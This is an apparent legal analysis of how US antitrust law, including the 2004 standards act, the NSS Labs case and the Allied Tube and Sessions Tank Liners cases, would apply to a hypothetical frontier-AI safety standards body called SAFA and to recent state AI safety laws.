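*Understanding "Balance" Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations* (Contreras, 2019) describes the Justice Department's 2019 argument about balance in the NSS Labs case, which concerned tests of security software. According to the complaint, the defendant standards group consisted mainly of companies that sold security software and included only a few that tested it. The department argued that the group might therefore lack the balance that the 2004 Act requires, and that the court should not assume it qualified for the Act's protection.

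Baron and colleagues find no generally accepted definition of balance, in the Act or elsewhere. They infer from the Act's statement of findings that Congress wanted to keep any single group from dominating, and conclude that it did not impose quotas. On that view, a court that found too few testing companies would still have to ask whether the software companies had used their numbers to control the decisions.

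The two positions are closer than they appear, because the department argued only that the group's status was a disputed question of fact, and a lopsided membership is some evidence of domination. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic held all the votes in SAFA, SAFA would probably fail under either approach. The disagreement would matter more if frontier developers held 40 percent of the votes, testers held 5 percent, and the developers often lost. SAFA would then look unbalanced by a simple count, but its voting record would suggest that nobody dominated it.

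There are good practical reasons to distrust quotas. Contreras cites a 1970s study of ASTM, a large American standards body with strict balance rules. Its formal committees met the quotas, but smaller working groups, made up largely of industry experts, did much of the detailed drafting. A balanced committee may therefore have only one draft to vote on. Quotas can also give a tiny group as much power as a much larger one.

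People who can speak for the public are also hard to find. Few consumer or labor groups employ experts in technical standards, and companies have sometimes represented consumers instead, as when the retailer Sears sat on ANSI's Consumer Council. In AI, a university researcher might seem independent but depend on a frontier developer for grants or computing power. ASTM has paid some public representatives' costs, and SAFA could do the same, though it would need to keep the founders from choosing who gets the money.

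Balance between sellers and buyers is different from balance between competing sellers. Baron and colleagues argue that a standards body has no duty to give competing technologies equal votes, because it exists partly to choose between them. If steel and plastic manufacturers had to agree on a standard for electrical conduit, they might compromise on one coated with both materials. A better safeguard is to make each side persuade people with no stake in either product. SAFA would not need to give open-weight developers as many votes as closed ones, as long as hospitals, testers and other outsiders had enough votes to decide between them.

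### How much protection good procedure gives

Good procedure makes it harder for members to misuse a standards body and helps the body prove that they did not. In 1962 the Justice Department obtained criminal indictments against the Johns-Manville Corporation and several of its employees. The government alleged that they had persuaded ASTM and another standards body to adopt specifications for asbestos-cement pipe that would keep out foreign competitors. ASTM escaped blame, and Baron and colleagues report that the judge later praised its balanced committees and scrupulous procedures.

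The case also shows the limits of procedure, since ASTM adopted the disputed specifications despite its careful rules. Technical experts may approve a requirement without noticing which companies it will put out of business. The 1998 circular in the Federal Register warned agencies that improperly conducted standards work can suppress competition and exclude safer or cheaper products.

A fair vote cannot legalize price fixing or any other agreement that antitrust law forbids. Holding a hearing would not make a harmful expulsion lawful, though the lack of one did not make the expulsion in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* illegal per se. Fair procedure is mainly useful as evidence. For example, a record showing that customers and independent testers asked for a recall requirement, and that the committee studied alternatives, would support the claim that the requirement has a real safety purpose.

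### The cost of speed and secrecy

SAFA's founders could object that AI develops too fast for these procedures. If members get 60 days to study a draft, 30 days to answer objections and another 60 for appeals, adopting a new test takes at least five months. Developers may have released several new models by then.

The history of computing gives this objection some support. In the late 1980s, large technology companies often turned to small, exclusive consortia because open standards bodies were slow to agree. According to Baron and colleagues, early Internet standards came from a fairly uniform group of engineers, while a rival project backed by many governments stalled over disputes among computer makers and telephone companies. The Internet group won, though complaints about its "autocratic" governance forced it to become more open in 1992.

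But those were compatibility standards, and an engineer could discover a bad one by trying to connect two computers. A bad test for biological misuse might go unnoticed for years, so outside criticism before adoption is more valuable. In an emergency, SAFA could quickly issue a temporary standard that expires after six months unless it passes the full procedure. A temporary standard could still hurt a small developer that cannot afford six months without customers, so SAFA should reserve it for urgent dangers.

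Keeping test questions secret is harder to reconcile with fair procedure. If SAFA published every question in a test of whether models help with biological weapons, developers could train their models to pass it, and the questions might be useful to terrorists. If SAFA kept the questions secret, a startup whose model failed could not tell whether they were fair. SAFA could publish the scoring method and the pass mark but show the questions only to a small group with security clearance, including testers and at least one expert chosen by open-weight developers. An independent reviewer with the same clearance could hear appeals.

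Some abuses would still be harder to catch than in an open process. Hydrolevel could respond only after it obtained a copy of ASME's letter, and James's role took years more to become known. ASME later learned to publish its interpretations. SAFA could not do that for every confidential one, but it could record who asked each question, who drafted the answer and whom they worked for, and let the independent reviewer inspect the file.

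## The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act

A standards body that follows fair procedures can still be sued, and a judgment like the one against ASME would bankrupt many such bodies. Congress reduced that danger in 2004 with the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act (the 2004 Act). The Act gave some standards bodies the protections that joint research projects had received in 1984 and joint production projects in 1993.

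According to a note to the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, Congress found that private standards had replaced thousands of the government's own specifications. Plaintiffs generally could not bring an antitrust suit over a standard that a government had written, but they could sue a private organization whose standard a government used. Congress thought these organizations would rarely be found liable, but it feared that the threat of lawsuits they had little money to defend would make them cut back their work.

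Congress also found that standards organizations "do not stand to benefit" from antitrust violations in the standards process. That is plausible for a nonprofit with members from many industries, but less so for a body run by three competitors.

### Who qualifies

To count as a *standards development organization*, a body must plan, develop, establish or coordinate voluntary consensus standards. Its procedures must provide for openness, balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus, in line with the government's 1998 circular. The Act does not create an agency to certify organizations in advance, so a body may not learn whether it qualifies until someone sues it.

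The definition expressly excludes the organization's participants. Google could help write every standard that a qualifying organization published and get none of the organization's protection. Under section 108 of the Act, courts must treat participants as they did before the Act. The section also preserves existing law for standards bodies that do not qualify, so failing to qualify is not itself a violation.

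### Which activities count

The Act covers an organization only while it develops, issues, revises, interprets or otherwise maintains a voluntary consensus standard, or uses one in conformity assessment. Decisions about its patent policy also count. Hardin presented his letter about fuel cutoffs as an interpretation of ASME's code, so an organization in ASME's position today could argue that the Act covers it. The plaintiff would answer that the letter's real purpose was to hurt a competitor.

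Congress excluded three activities:

- exchanging information among competitors about costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution, unless the work on a standard reasonably requires it
- dividing a market with a competitor
- agreeing to set or restrain prices

SAFA's testers, for example, might need to know when each developer's next model will be ready, but the developers would find it much harder to explain why they had to tell one another. Group boycotts are not on the list, but an organization that arranged one would still have to show that it was developing or applying a standard at the time.

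### The guarantee of the rule of reason

Section 4302 requires courts to judge a qualifying organization's standards development activity under the rule of reason, rather than as illegal per se, in both state and federal antitrust cases. The court must consider effects on research and development as well as on products, and it may take worldwide capacity into account. SAFA could cite the provision on worldwide capacity if it wanted to count Chinese models as competition.

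Courts normally apply the rule of reason to genuine standard setting even without the Act, so its guarantee matters most when a plaintiff alleges that a standard was part of a group boycott, as Radiant Burners did. If the American Gas Association had qualified under a similar law, Radiant Burners would have had to prove that the Association's testing harmed competition. The utilities that allegedly withheld gas would still have faced the per se rule.

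### Notifying the agencies

The rule of reason applies automatically, but an organization has to notify the government to avoid treble damages. It has 90 days from the start of a standards development activity to send the Justice Department and the FTC its name, its main address and documents that show the nature and scope of the work. One of the agencies then has 30 days to publish a general description in the Federal Register. The limit on damages takes effect on publication or at the end of the 30 days, whichever comes first.

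The limit applies only to claims filed after the notification takes effect. Suppose SAFA starts work on a test on January 10, notifies the agencies on April 5, and its notice is published on May 1. A startup that sues on April 20 can still seek treble damages, while one that sues over the same conduct on May 10 can recover only its actual loss.

The organization must file again when its standards work changes or expands. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA* sets a 90-day deadline for this filing too. If SAFA notified the agencies about a biological test and later started certifying auditors, it would need a second notification to cover the new work.

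Publication does not mean that the government approves of the standard. Under the U.S. Code (2011), an organization can use its notification in court only to show that it is entitled to the limit on damages. The agencies keep the submitted documents confidential, and the organization can withdraw its notification before publication if it gives up the limit.

### Damages for the organization and its members

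A plaintiff who wins against a notified organization recovers only its actual loss, interest on that loss, and its legal costs, including a reasonable attorney's fee. This limit also covers suits by state governments and claims under state antitrust laws. It does not apply if the conduct violates an earlier antitrust order against the same kind of activity.

Section 4303(e), which the U.S. Code labels a rule of construction, keeps the limit from helping the companies behind a standard. It preserves the full liability of any person, other than the organization itself, who meets all three of these conditions:

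- The person took part in the unlawful standards activity, directly or through an employee or agent.
- The person is not a full-time employee of the organization.
- The person is in a business likely to benefit directly from the activity, or works for someone who is.

An OpenAI engineer who helped write an unlawful SAFA standard would meet all three conditions, and so would OpenAI. A full-time SAFA employee would not, and neither would a professor with no commercial interest in the result. A court would have to decide whether such people are also spared treble damages. Congress may have meant to spare them, but the limit itself refers only to claims against the organization.

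Suppose that SAFA qualifies under the Act and that an unlawful SAFA standard costs a startup $10 million. The court enters judgment three years later, the interest rate is 4 percent a year, and the startup's lawyers cost $3 million. The table uses these invented figures and simple interest.

| Who pays | Damages | Interest before judgment | Startup's legal fees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFA, if it notified the agencies | $10 million | $1.2 million | $3 million | $14.2 million |
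| SAFA, if it did not | $30 million | Usually none | $3 million | $33 million |
| A member company, in either case | $30 million | Usually none | $3 million | $33 million |

Notification would save SAFA $18.8 million but would save its members nothing. If the startup won against both SAFA and Google, it could not collect twice for the same loss, but it could probably still collect the full $30 million in damages. Google would have to pay whatever SAFA did not.

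### Fee awards

A defendant who wins an ordinary antitrust case usually pays its own lawyers, but under Section 4304 the court must award fees to a winning defendant if the claim, or the plaintiff's conduct of the case, was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith. A plaintiff who brings a reasonable case and loses owes no fees. The defendant's protection does not depend on notification.

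The fee rules do not apply to interested companies that took part in an unlawful standards activity. As worded in the U.S. Code, this exclusion depends on a finding that someone violated the antitrust laws. A member company that defeated a baseless suit might therefore seek its fees too, though the plaintiff would have a good counterargument under section 108.

### NSS Labs: a testing standard written by the tested

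One federal case, over a standard for testing security software, came close to deciding who qualifies under the Act.

NSS Labs tested programs that protect computers and phones from attack. It compared competing products, often without the makers' cooperation, and sold the results. It also belonged to the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), which had existed since 2008. Most makers of such software were also members, and they could easily outvote the few testing companies.

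The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* sets out what NSS Labs alleged. Several software makers met at a San Francisco conference in February 2017. They agreed that AMTSO would adopt a testing standard and that they would refuse to deal with any tester that did not follow it. In May 2018, AMTSO adopted the standard, which let testers choose their methods but required them to show software makers the test plan in advance. NSS Labs believed this would let the makers adjust their products to pass.

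That same month, a Symantec employee told AMTSO's members by email that Symantec would not deal with testers that ignored the standard. Other software makers announced the same policy at a meeting two days later. NSS Labs also alleged that the makers had agreed on license terms that barred customers from letting anyone use their copies for comparative tests.

NSS Labs sued AMTSO, Symantec, ESET and CrowdStrike in September 2018. According to TechTarget's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET*, CrowdStrike settled in May 2019, and NSS Labs retracted its unfavorable test results for CrowdStrike's product, admitted they were incomplete and apologized.

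The remaining defendants asked the judge to dismiss the suit. AMTSO argued that the 2004 Act ruled out any per se claim against it. Symantec and ESET wanted the judge to extend that protection to them as AMTSO's members, even though the Act's definition of a standards development organization excludes participants.

### The Justice Department steps in

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), filed in June, urged the judge not to dismiss the per se claims on the basis of the Act, because whether AMTSO was balanced was a question of fact. AMTSO had conceded that software makers outnumbered testers. The department considered balance especially important because a group that dominates a standards body can get around the other safeguards.

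The department also wanted AMTSO to bear the burden of proving that it qualified, though it knew of no earlier decision on the point. It reasoned that AMTSO was in the best position to explain its own procedures, and that courts should read exemptions from antitrust law narrowly. The department thought the complaint raised enough doubt about AMTSO's balance for the case to continue even if NSS Labs bore the burden.

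AMTSO replied that this reading would "eviscerate" the Act, according to its lawyers in Schwabe's *Ruling in NSS Labs Inc. v. CrowdStrike Inc. et al*. They warned that standards bodies would have to go to trial to prove that they qualified. Both sides had a point. It is reasonable to ask a standards body for evidence because it has its own minutes and voting records, but the cost of a long lawsuit was one of Congress's concerns. A court could examine the body's written procedures and a sample of its votes to address whether it qualifies before the parties exchange other evidence.

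### The dismissal

Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed all the claims in August 2019 but let NSS Labs amend its complaint. She thought there might be factual questions about whether the Act applied, partly because AMTSO's standard did not prescribe how to test and mainly covered the information that testers and software makers had to exchange. She did not have to answer those questions because the per se claims failed on other grounds.

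The standard's foreword helped the defendants a great deal. It said that unfair or opaque tests waste software makers' money and that better communication would make testing fairer. Judge Freeman considered this a plausible benefit to competition, which made the per se rule inappropriate. Other judges in the same district have preferred to wait for evidence before deciding which rule applies. Their approach seems safer, because any standards body can claim such benefits in a foreword.

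Freeman also looked for the usual signs of a per se illegal boycott. She found no facts showing that the defendants had cut NSS Labs off from something it needed to compete. She could not tell whether Symantec and ESET made up 1 percent or 100 percent of NSS Labs' potential customers among software makers.

The rule-of-reason claims also failed. NSS Labs had not identified the products that customers could use as substitutes, so the judge could not define the market or find that the defendants had power in it. She also saw no antitrust injury from AMTSO's vote, because the standard was voluntary and NSS Labs was ignoring it.

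AMTSO and ESET had a further defense, because AMTSO had only adopted a voluntary standard by a vote of its members, and ESET had voted against it. NSS Labs also did not allege that ESET had attended the 2017 meeting. Symantec did not dispute the alleged conspiracy at this stage, so the claim against it failed mainly because the complaint had gaps on the market and the harm to competition. NSS Labs might have been able to fill those gaps.

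NSS Labs dropped the suit in December 2019. Its chief executive said AMTSO had become fairer and more balanced during the previous year. An AMTSO board member called the lawsuit "disruptive, expensive, and without merit". No court decided whether AMTSO qualified under the Act or which side had to prove it.

SAFA would be in a similar position if its founders outvoted the people who test their models. Its standards could include an honest explanation of how they help customers, as AMTSO's did. But if a founder told the other members in writing that it would not deal with testers who ignored the standard, a startup with a better complaint than NSS Labs's could well survive a motion to dismiss.

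### Would SAFA qualify?

SAFA cannot yet show that it would qualify, because its founders have not announced most of the necessary facts. The Frontier Model Forum has existed since 2023, so it is easier to judge whether it would qualify.

| Requirement | SAFA, as reported | Frontier Model Forum | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary consensus standards | Reportedly voluntary; drafting process unknown | Publishes reports and recommended practices | Written standards adopted through a full consensus procedure |
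| Openness | Membership undecided | Probably fails, since only frontier developers can join | Customers, testers and other developers can take part |
| Balance | Voting rules undecided | Probably fails, since all members develop frontier models | No single group controls the decisions |
| Due process | Unknown | Unclear | Public procedures, time to study drafts, fair treatment of objections |
| Appeals | Unknown | Unclear | An impartial panel for procedural complaints |
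| Consensus | Unknown | Agreement among developers is not enough | General agreement across different interests |

If SAFA launched with only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as voting members, it would almost certainly fail the openness and balance requirements. Adding outside directors would not fix this if only frontier developers could vote on the standards. The founders could share the votes among developers, customers, testers and independent researchers, and let open-weight developers help draft any standard that might affect them.

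Congress's findings describe what it expected in more detail than the definition does, including notice to everyone known to be affected by a standard. SAFA would therefore be wise to notify Meta and the open-weight developers now, even though its first evaluations will reportedly leave them out. An open process would also have to give critics like Meta a chance to object.

The findings also mention "substantial agreement" on all material points and ready access to essential information about proposed standards. If SAFA kept its test questions secret, it would have to persuade a court that the scoring method and pass mark are the essential information.

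Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House has been considering whether to give its September safety accord legal force. Even if a government later required companies to follow a SAFA standard, the standard would not necessarily lose its "voluntary" status, since Congress passed the Act partly to protect organizations that write standards governments use. Penalties imposed by SAFA itself would be more of a problem, which SAFA could avoid by letting members reject any standard without losing their membership.

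### Which of SAFA's jobs would count

Even if SAFA qualified, the Act would cover only some of its planned work. It would cover writing a test for biological misuse and certifying auditors against a published standard. It would also cover running safety tests to check whether a model met one of SAFA's own consensus standards, but it might not cover running a test that SAFA improvised for a single model.

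SAFA's founders also want it to work out what AI companies' existing safety promises mean in practice. The Act covers interpreting a voluntary consensus standard, but a promise that one company made on its own is not one. SAFA would first have to turn the promises into a common standard, using the full procedure.

It is less clear whether the Act would cover rules for reporting incidents. Like AMTSO's standard, they would govern the exchange of information rather than how products are tested. The 1998 circular's definition of a standard includes management practices, so the rules would probably count as a standard. The reports companies then sent each other would be a separate activity, which the Act might not cover. A joint slowdown in development, which Hassabis suggested his proposed body could coordinate, would be even harder to describe as writing or applying a standard.

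### What the Frontier Model Forum would have to change

The Forum would need a larger redesign than SAFA, which has not yet settled its rules. The Forum could open its membership, but outsiders might then get access to the threat information that members now share in confidence.

A separate standards arm would be more practical. Hospitals, testers and open-weight developers could vote there on standards, such as one for biological testing, while the Forum limited its confidential exchanges to members. The arm would need control over its final decisions, because frontier developers would still dominate the result if the Forum's board could overrule it.

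Either group could also hand its drafts to an existing body such as INCITS, which already has accredited procedures. INCITS could then claim the Act's protection, but the group that wrote the drafts could not. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts, who praised the established international bodies for their reputation and sound processes but said these bodies struggled with the speed and complexity of AI. Roberts and Ziosi concluded that such bodies should not try to standardize frontier AI as such. A company that wants a test ready before its next release may decide that the Act's benefits are not worth the delay.

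### How little a qualifying organization gets

The Act gives a qualifying organization very little protection. Courts must judge its conduct under the rule of reason, which they would probably have applied anyway. It recovers its legal fees if a plaintiff brings a baseless case. If it notifies the agencies in time and later loses a suit, it pays the plaintiff's actual damages instead of triple that amount, but a judgment for $10 million plus costs could still ruin a small nonprofit.

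The Act does not make an unlawful standard lawful. The government can still sue, and a court can still order the organization to stop using a standard. If courts adopt the Justice Department's position on the burden of proof, the organization may also have to spend a lot of money to show that the Act applies. AMTSO's lawyers wrote in 2019 that there was little evidence that the Act had limited liability as intended. Although they were defending a client, the case supports their complaint, since AMTSO won on other grounds.

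Frontier developers have even less to gain from the 2004 Act. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter them from useful cooperation such as joint safety testing. The Act does not reduce that risk for the developers, which have far more money than SAFA would and are the obvious targets for a plaintiff.

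The older part of the same law may be more useful to the companies. It protects the parties to a *joint venture* for work such as experiments, testing basic engineering techniques, and exchanging research information. The rule of reason applies to them automatically. They can also limit the damages they owe to the plaintiff's actual loss by notifying the agencies within 90 days of signing a written agreement. They must name every participant and report changes in membership.

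Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could use this route for joint research on how to measure whether a model helps people make biological weapons. They could not use it for a promise to withhold models that did badly on the resulting test, because Congress excluded most agreements that restrict what the parties sell.

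## Standards that governments adopt or enforce

The 2004 Act gives almost no protection to companies that write a standard together, but they may be protected if a government is involved. Companies are allowed to ask a government for laws that hurt their competitors, and if the government agrees, antitrust law generally treats the result as the government's decision. Whether this rule protects the people behind a private standard depends on who made the decision and what caused the harm.

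### The freedom to ask for anticompetitive laws

*Noerr-Pennington immunity* shields people and companies from antitrust liability for genuine efforts to persuade government. It is named after two Supreme Court cases. In the first, *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), truckers sued a group of railroads over a publicity campaign claiming that heavy trucks damaged roads and broke the law. The campaign helped bring about laws unfavorable to trucking in several states, and the truckers lost some customers because of it.

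The truckers lost, even though the railroads had used deception and wanted to destroy them as competitors. The Court reasoned that the Sherman Act regulates business, not politics, and that people who feared antitrust suits would stop telling lawmakers what they wanted. It treated the truckers' loss of customers as an "incidental" effect of the campaign, so the railroads did not have to pay for it. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) applied the rule to lobbying executive officials, and a 1972 case extended it to agencies and courts.

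The immunity does not cover a *sham*, an effort not genuinely aimed at getting the government to act. In *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), the Supreme Court set a two-step test for lawsuits. A suit is a sham only if no reasonable person could expect to win it and the company that filed it meant to hurt a competitor through the litigation itself. London, Mulligan and Richardson (2024) explain in *9th Circuit Reaffirms Expansive First Amendment Petition Rights in Real Estate Lawsuit* that some appeals courts apply both steps to every sham case. Others, including the Ninth Circuit, ask whether a company filed a series of suits essentially to harass someone, but the Ninth Circuit has never defined how many suits make a series.

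An AI developer that sincerely asks a state agency to ban a competitor's model is safe from antitrust liability even if its motive is greed, but it probably isn't safe if it files 20 groundless complaints in the hope that the competitor will run out of money answering them.

### Allied Tube: a packed meeting

The National Fire Protection Association is a private organization whose members include manufacturers, insurers, firefighters and public officials. It publishes the National Electrical Code, a model set of rules for wiring buildings. The U.S. Supreme Court described in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) how steel manufacturers kept a competing product out of the code's 1981 edition.

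Electricians run wires through hollow tubes called conduit, and in 1980 almost all of it was steel. That year Indian Head began selling plastic conduit, which it said was more flexible, cheaper to install and less likely to cause short circuits. But there was a scientific basis for concern that the plastic might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. One of the Association's professional panels approved Indian Head's proposal to add plastic conduit to the code, leaving the final decision to a simple majority of the members at the 1980 annual meeting.

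Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, met with other steel companies and its sales agents to plan their response. Together they recruited 230 people to join the Association and vote against plastic. Allied recruited 155 of them, including employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' membership, registration and attendance.

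At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote. Few of the recruits had the technical documents needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke. The proposal in favor of plastic lost by 394 votes to 390, and would have passed if five recruits had not voted. Indian Head appealed to the Association's board, which decided that the steel companies had circumvented its rules but not broken them.

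Indian Head sued in 1981. The jury found that Allied had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe, but had subverted the Association's process and unreasonably restrained trade. It awarded $3.8 million in lost profits, or $11.4 million after trebling. The trial judge overturned the verdict, ruling that Allied was immune. An appeals court reversed that decision, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal by seven votes to two.

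The Association accepted plastic conduit for buildings of fewer than three stories in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987. Hovenkamp writes that sales then grew rapidly.

### Why Allied had no immunity

Allied compared the Association to a legislature because so many governments adopted its code. Twenty-five states and the District of Columbia had adopted the edition in question word for word, and 19 other states had adopted it with only minor changes. The Court rejected the comparison because no government had given the Association any official authority, its members did not answer to the public, and many of them stood to profit from restricting competition.

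Allied also argued that it had packed the meeting to influence those governments. The Court accepted that this aim was genuine, so the conduct was not a sham, but it held that such an aim does not excuse every method. For example, competitors cannot fix a price just because they plan to recommend it to a regulator, and they are not immune if they jointly cut output to dramatize their industry's troubles and spur legislation.

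If frontier developers agreed to stop releasing models until Congress passed a safety law, the Noerr-Pennington doctrine would probably not protect the agreement, even if they sincerely wanted the law. They could still campaign for the law together.

The most important difference from *Noerr* was that Allied had helped make the Association's decision, whereas the railroads had tried to persuade officials, who then made up their own minds. The Court held that a company with an economic interest has no immunity when it exercises decision-making authority in a private association of market participants, at least for harm that the resulting standard does "of its own force in the marketplace". Allied could still lobby governments directly or present accurate scientific evidence to an impartial standards body.

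In *Allied Tube*, the Court noted that many standards bodies consist of experts with no economic interest in suppressing competition, and said its holding did not cover mere efforts to persuade such a body. SAFA's founders would therefore have a better claim to immunity if they argued their case to independent experts and left the voting to them. The Court called *Allied Tube* "close to the line", so even small differences in how a body makes decisions could matter.

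Justice Byron White, in dissent, thought the ruling would discourage useful work on private codes. Legislatures relied on more than 400 code-writing bodies because the bodies' members understood the products, and most people who understand a product make or sell it. White worried that a manufacturer that honestly warned of a competitor's fire hazard might have to defend its motives before a jury. The ruling creates that risk, but a defendant without immunity can still win on the merits, as the eye doctors' association did a year later in *Schachar*.

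### Sessions Tank Liners: when officials cause the harm

The jury in *Allied Tube* awarded Indian Head damages for sales lost where plastic conduit was legal but exclusion from the code had hurt the product's reputation. It awarded nothing for sales lost because governments had adopted the code. In *Sessions Tank Liners*, by contrast, every loss the plaintiff could prove resulted from the actions of public officials.

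Sessions repaired leaking underground fuel tanks by coating the inside with epoxy. The lining cost about as much as a new tank, but the owner did not have to dig up the old one or close the business for long. Joor made new steel tanks. In most places where Sessions worked, it needed a permit from the local fire chief, and it had little trouble getting one.

In *Sessions Tank Liners, Inc. v. Joor Manufacturing, Inc.*, Judge Canby (1994) recounts that Joor's president, Howard Robbins, volunteered for a subcommittee revising a model fire code published by the Western Fire Chiefs Association. Robbins falsely told the subcommittee that lining a tank would void its safety certification from Underwriters Laboratories, and he made unfounded claims that lining was dangerous. Sessions gave a presentation at the subcommittee's last meeting. After Sessions's representatives left, Robbins persuaded the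 members, who knew that he sold new tanks, to require the removal of leaking ones.

The fire chiefs approved the new rule with little or no committee discussion. Robbins wrote to fire officials and customer groups about it, and officials in many places began refusing permits. In *Sessions Tank Liners, Inc. v. Joor Mfg., Inc.*, the trial judge, Pfaelzer (1991), concluded that the rule in effect banned tank lining and held Joor liable.

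The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision two to one, even though it accepted that Robbins had lied. Sessions had not proved that any customer in a place where lining was still allowed had turned it down because of the code. Since all its proven losses came from refused permits, Canby held that Joor was immune, whatever methods Robbins had used. Otherwise, courts would have to examine public officials' decisions to find out what had influenced them. The court also rejected a claim under California's law against interfering with another company's business.

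The result is hard on Sessions, because the trial judge had already found that the officials relied on the false statements. But if the immunity disappeared whenever lobbying worked, it would protect only failed lobbying. Canby reasoned that officials, unlike private competitors, are accountable to the public for their decisions. That accountability is less reassuring when officials adopt a technical code without checking it, as a town fire department probably would.

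### Separating the two kinds of harm

Suppose SAFA adopts a recall requirement that an open-weight startup cannot meet, and a court finds that SAFA's founders rigged the vote. In this example, with invented figures, the startup has lost $9 million. It lost $3 million because hospitals in states with no law on the subject trusted SAFA's standard and took their business elsewhere. It lost the other $6 million in a state whose legislature copied the standard into law.

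| Cause of the loss | Loss | Damages after trebling |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that chose to follow the standard | $3 million | $9 million |
| A state law that required it | $6 million | $0 |

The startup would have to show why it lost each customer. If every hospital said only that "the rules have changed", the startup might recover no damages. The founders' potential liability would also shrink as more states adopted the standard, even though the startup would be worse off.

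### What the state AI laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, and all three laws refer to private standards. Their main duties apply to *large frontier developers*, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

California's SB 53 requires such a developer to publish a safety framework. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, the framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law does not name a standard or require the developer to adopt one, so a developer could apparently comply by explaining that it had considered a SAFA test and rejected it.

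The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses nearly the same words but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the matter. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact an AI safety law and the first to require outside audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's wording on standards. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no amendment after the Senate approved that text, so the same text should have become law. The framework and audit duties begin in 2028.

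None of the three laws defines "industry-consensus best practices". A practice that only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed on might not qualify, since three companies are not the whole industry. Approval from a wider group, including developers of open-weight models, would make it much easier to argue that the practice reflects industry consensus.

The laws can still give a private standard legal force indirectly, because a developer must comply with the framework it publishes. If Anthropic wrote in its framework that it would run SAFA's biological test before every release, it could break the law by skipping the test. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that had never committed to running the test would not face this penalty for skipping it.

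A legislature that tells developers to describe their approach to best practices has not chosen any particular practice, which matters under *Allied Tube*. If the founders put an exclusionary SAFA standard into their frameworks, and hospitals then avoided a startup that did not meet it, the harm would come from private decisions, and the founders could not easily attribute it to the legislature.

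Illinois also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". SAFA's planned qualifications for auditors could come to be treated as part of those standards, although the law does not mention SAFA. Developers might then avoid an auditor that SAFA had rejected, for fear that its audits would not count. SAFA might be unable to do the audits itself, because the law bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. If the founders paid for most of SAFA's budget, SAFA's audits of them would be open to challenge.

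None of the laws gives a developer a presumption of compliance for following a private standard, whereas European law does so for harmonised standards. A developer can follow certain federal rules on incident reporting instead of the state's, but it can't substitute a private body's rules. SAFA's reporting rules could become a substitute only if a federal agency adopted them and the state accepted the resulting federal rules.

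### A company lobbies a legislature

Suppose Google and OpenAI jointly ask a state legislature to require a recall procedure for every frontier model, knowing that open-weight developers cannot comply. The legislature agrees, and a startup loses its customers in the state. Google and OpenAI are immune from antitrust liability, even if internal emails show that they wanted to get rid of the startup.

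SAFA's founders would have the same protection if they lobbied an agency. California's Department of Technology must consider each year whether to recommend new definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", taking into account international standards and advice from industry and the open-source community. The founders can urge it to recommend SAFA's definition. OpenAI has already asked the federal government to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves, according to Stan, and antitrust law does not prohibit such a request.

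The founders would lose this protection if they did privately what they were asking the legislature to do. An agreement to deny the startup computing power while the bill was pending would be an ordinary boycott. In *Allied Tube*, the Court suggested that false statements under oath to a legislative committee might also be unprotected, even though deceptive publicity is protected.

### A company votes in a body whose text the law cites

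Suppose a state requires every model sold to hospitals to pass "SAFA's biological test, 2027 edition". Google voted for that edition and has an interest in the outcome, so it has no immunity under *Allied Tube* for any harm the test causes in other states, where hospitals use it voluntarily. To hold Google liable for that harm, a plaintiff would still have to prove that the test unreasonably restrained trade.

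Inside the state, Google would probably be immune, because the legislature had read a particular text and chosen it. Immunity is less certain if the law instead requires "SAFA's biological test, as revised from time to time", because SAFA's founders could then change the law by voting. Canby justified immunity by pointing to disinterested officials who had to answer for their decisions. No such official would have approved the new version, so a court could reasonably treat the revision as a private act.

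A legislature can avoid this problem by citing a specific edition of the standard. But an old test may then stay in force after better ones become available, which in AI could easily happen within a year.

### A company supplies false test data

Suppose a developer tells SAFA that a competitor's safeguard failed in 40 percent of attacks when the true figure was 4 percent. SAFA believes it and writes a standard that excludes the safeguard.

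If hospitals then choose to stop buying the competitor's model, the developer is in roughly the position of McDonnell & Miller, which used a misleading letter from ASME against Hydrolevel. The developer has no immunity for those lost sales. If the competitor's only losses come from a state adopting the standard, *Sessions Tank Liners* would protect the developer despite the lie. The competitor would need to find at least some customers who had relied on the standard where no law required it.

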